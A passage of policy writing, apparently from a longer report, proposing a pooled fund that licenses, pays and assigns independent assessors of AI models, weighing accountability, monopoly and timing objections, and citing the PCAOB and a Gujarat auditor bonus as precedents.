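*Key Institutional Considerations* offers a detailed reply. One fund can pay many assessors, and its design would divide up the power:

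- One body would license assessors. A separately governed administrator would collect the money and assign the work, and neither developers nor assessors could help to govern it.
- A public authority would approve the fund's budget and fees, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for the PCAOB. Independent auditors would check its accounts every year and publish the results.
- Assessors would submit plans for each job, and the administrator would compare prices only among those good enough to do it. If several qualified, rotation or open competition would keep the work from always going to established firms.
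- Part of the money would go to training, shared methods and new assessors.

A developer could object to an assessor that had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but could not choose the replacement. Assessors would not earn more for finding more faults. The Gujarat bonus fits that rule because it rewarded auditors when their results matched the repeat checks, regardless of how much the plant polluted.

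This design answers most of the accountability objection but not all of the monopoly objection. Even with ten assessors competing, the fund would be their main customer, and an assessor that criticised the fund could lose most of its income. Choosing at random among qualified assessors would limit the administrator's power to punish critics. Foundations and governments could also help by continuing to fund some assessors directly, so that an assessor out of favour with the fund could survive and publish.

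Delay is a more practical problem. Evaluators get so little notice of a new model that the fund would have no time to invite bids and compare plans. It would have to assign assessors to developers in advance, perhaps for terms of two or three years, and invite bids only for special studies that could wait.
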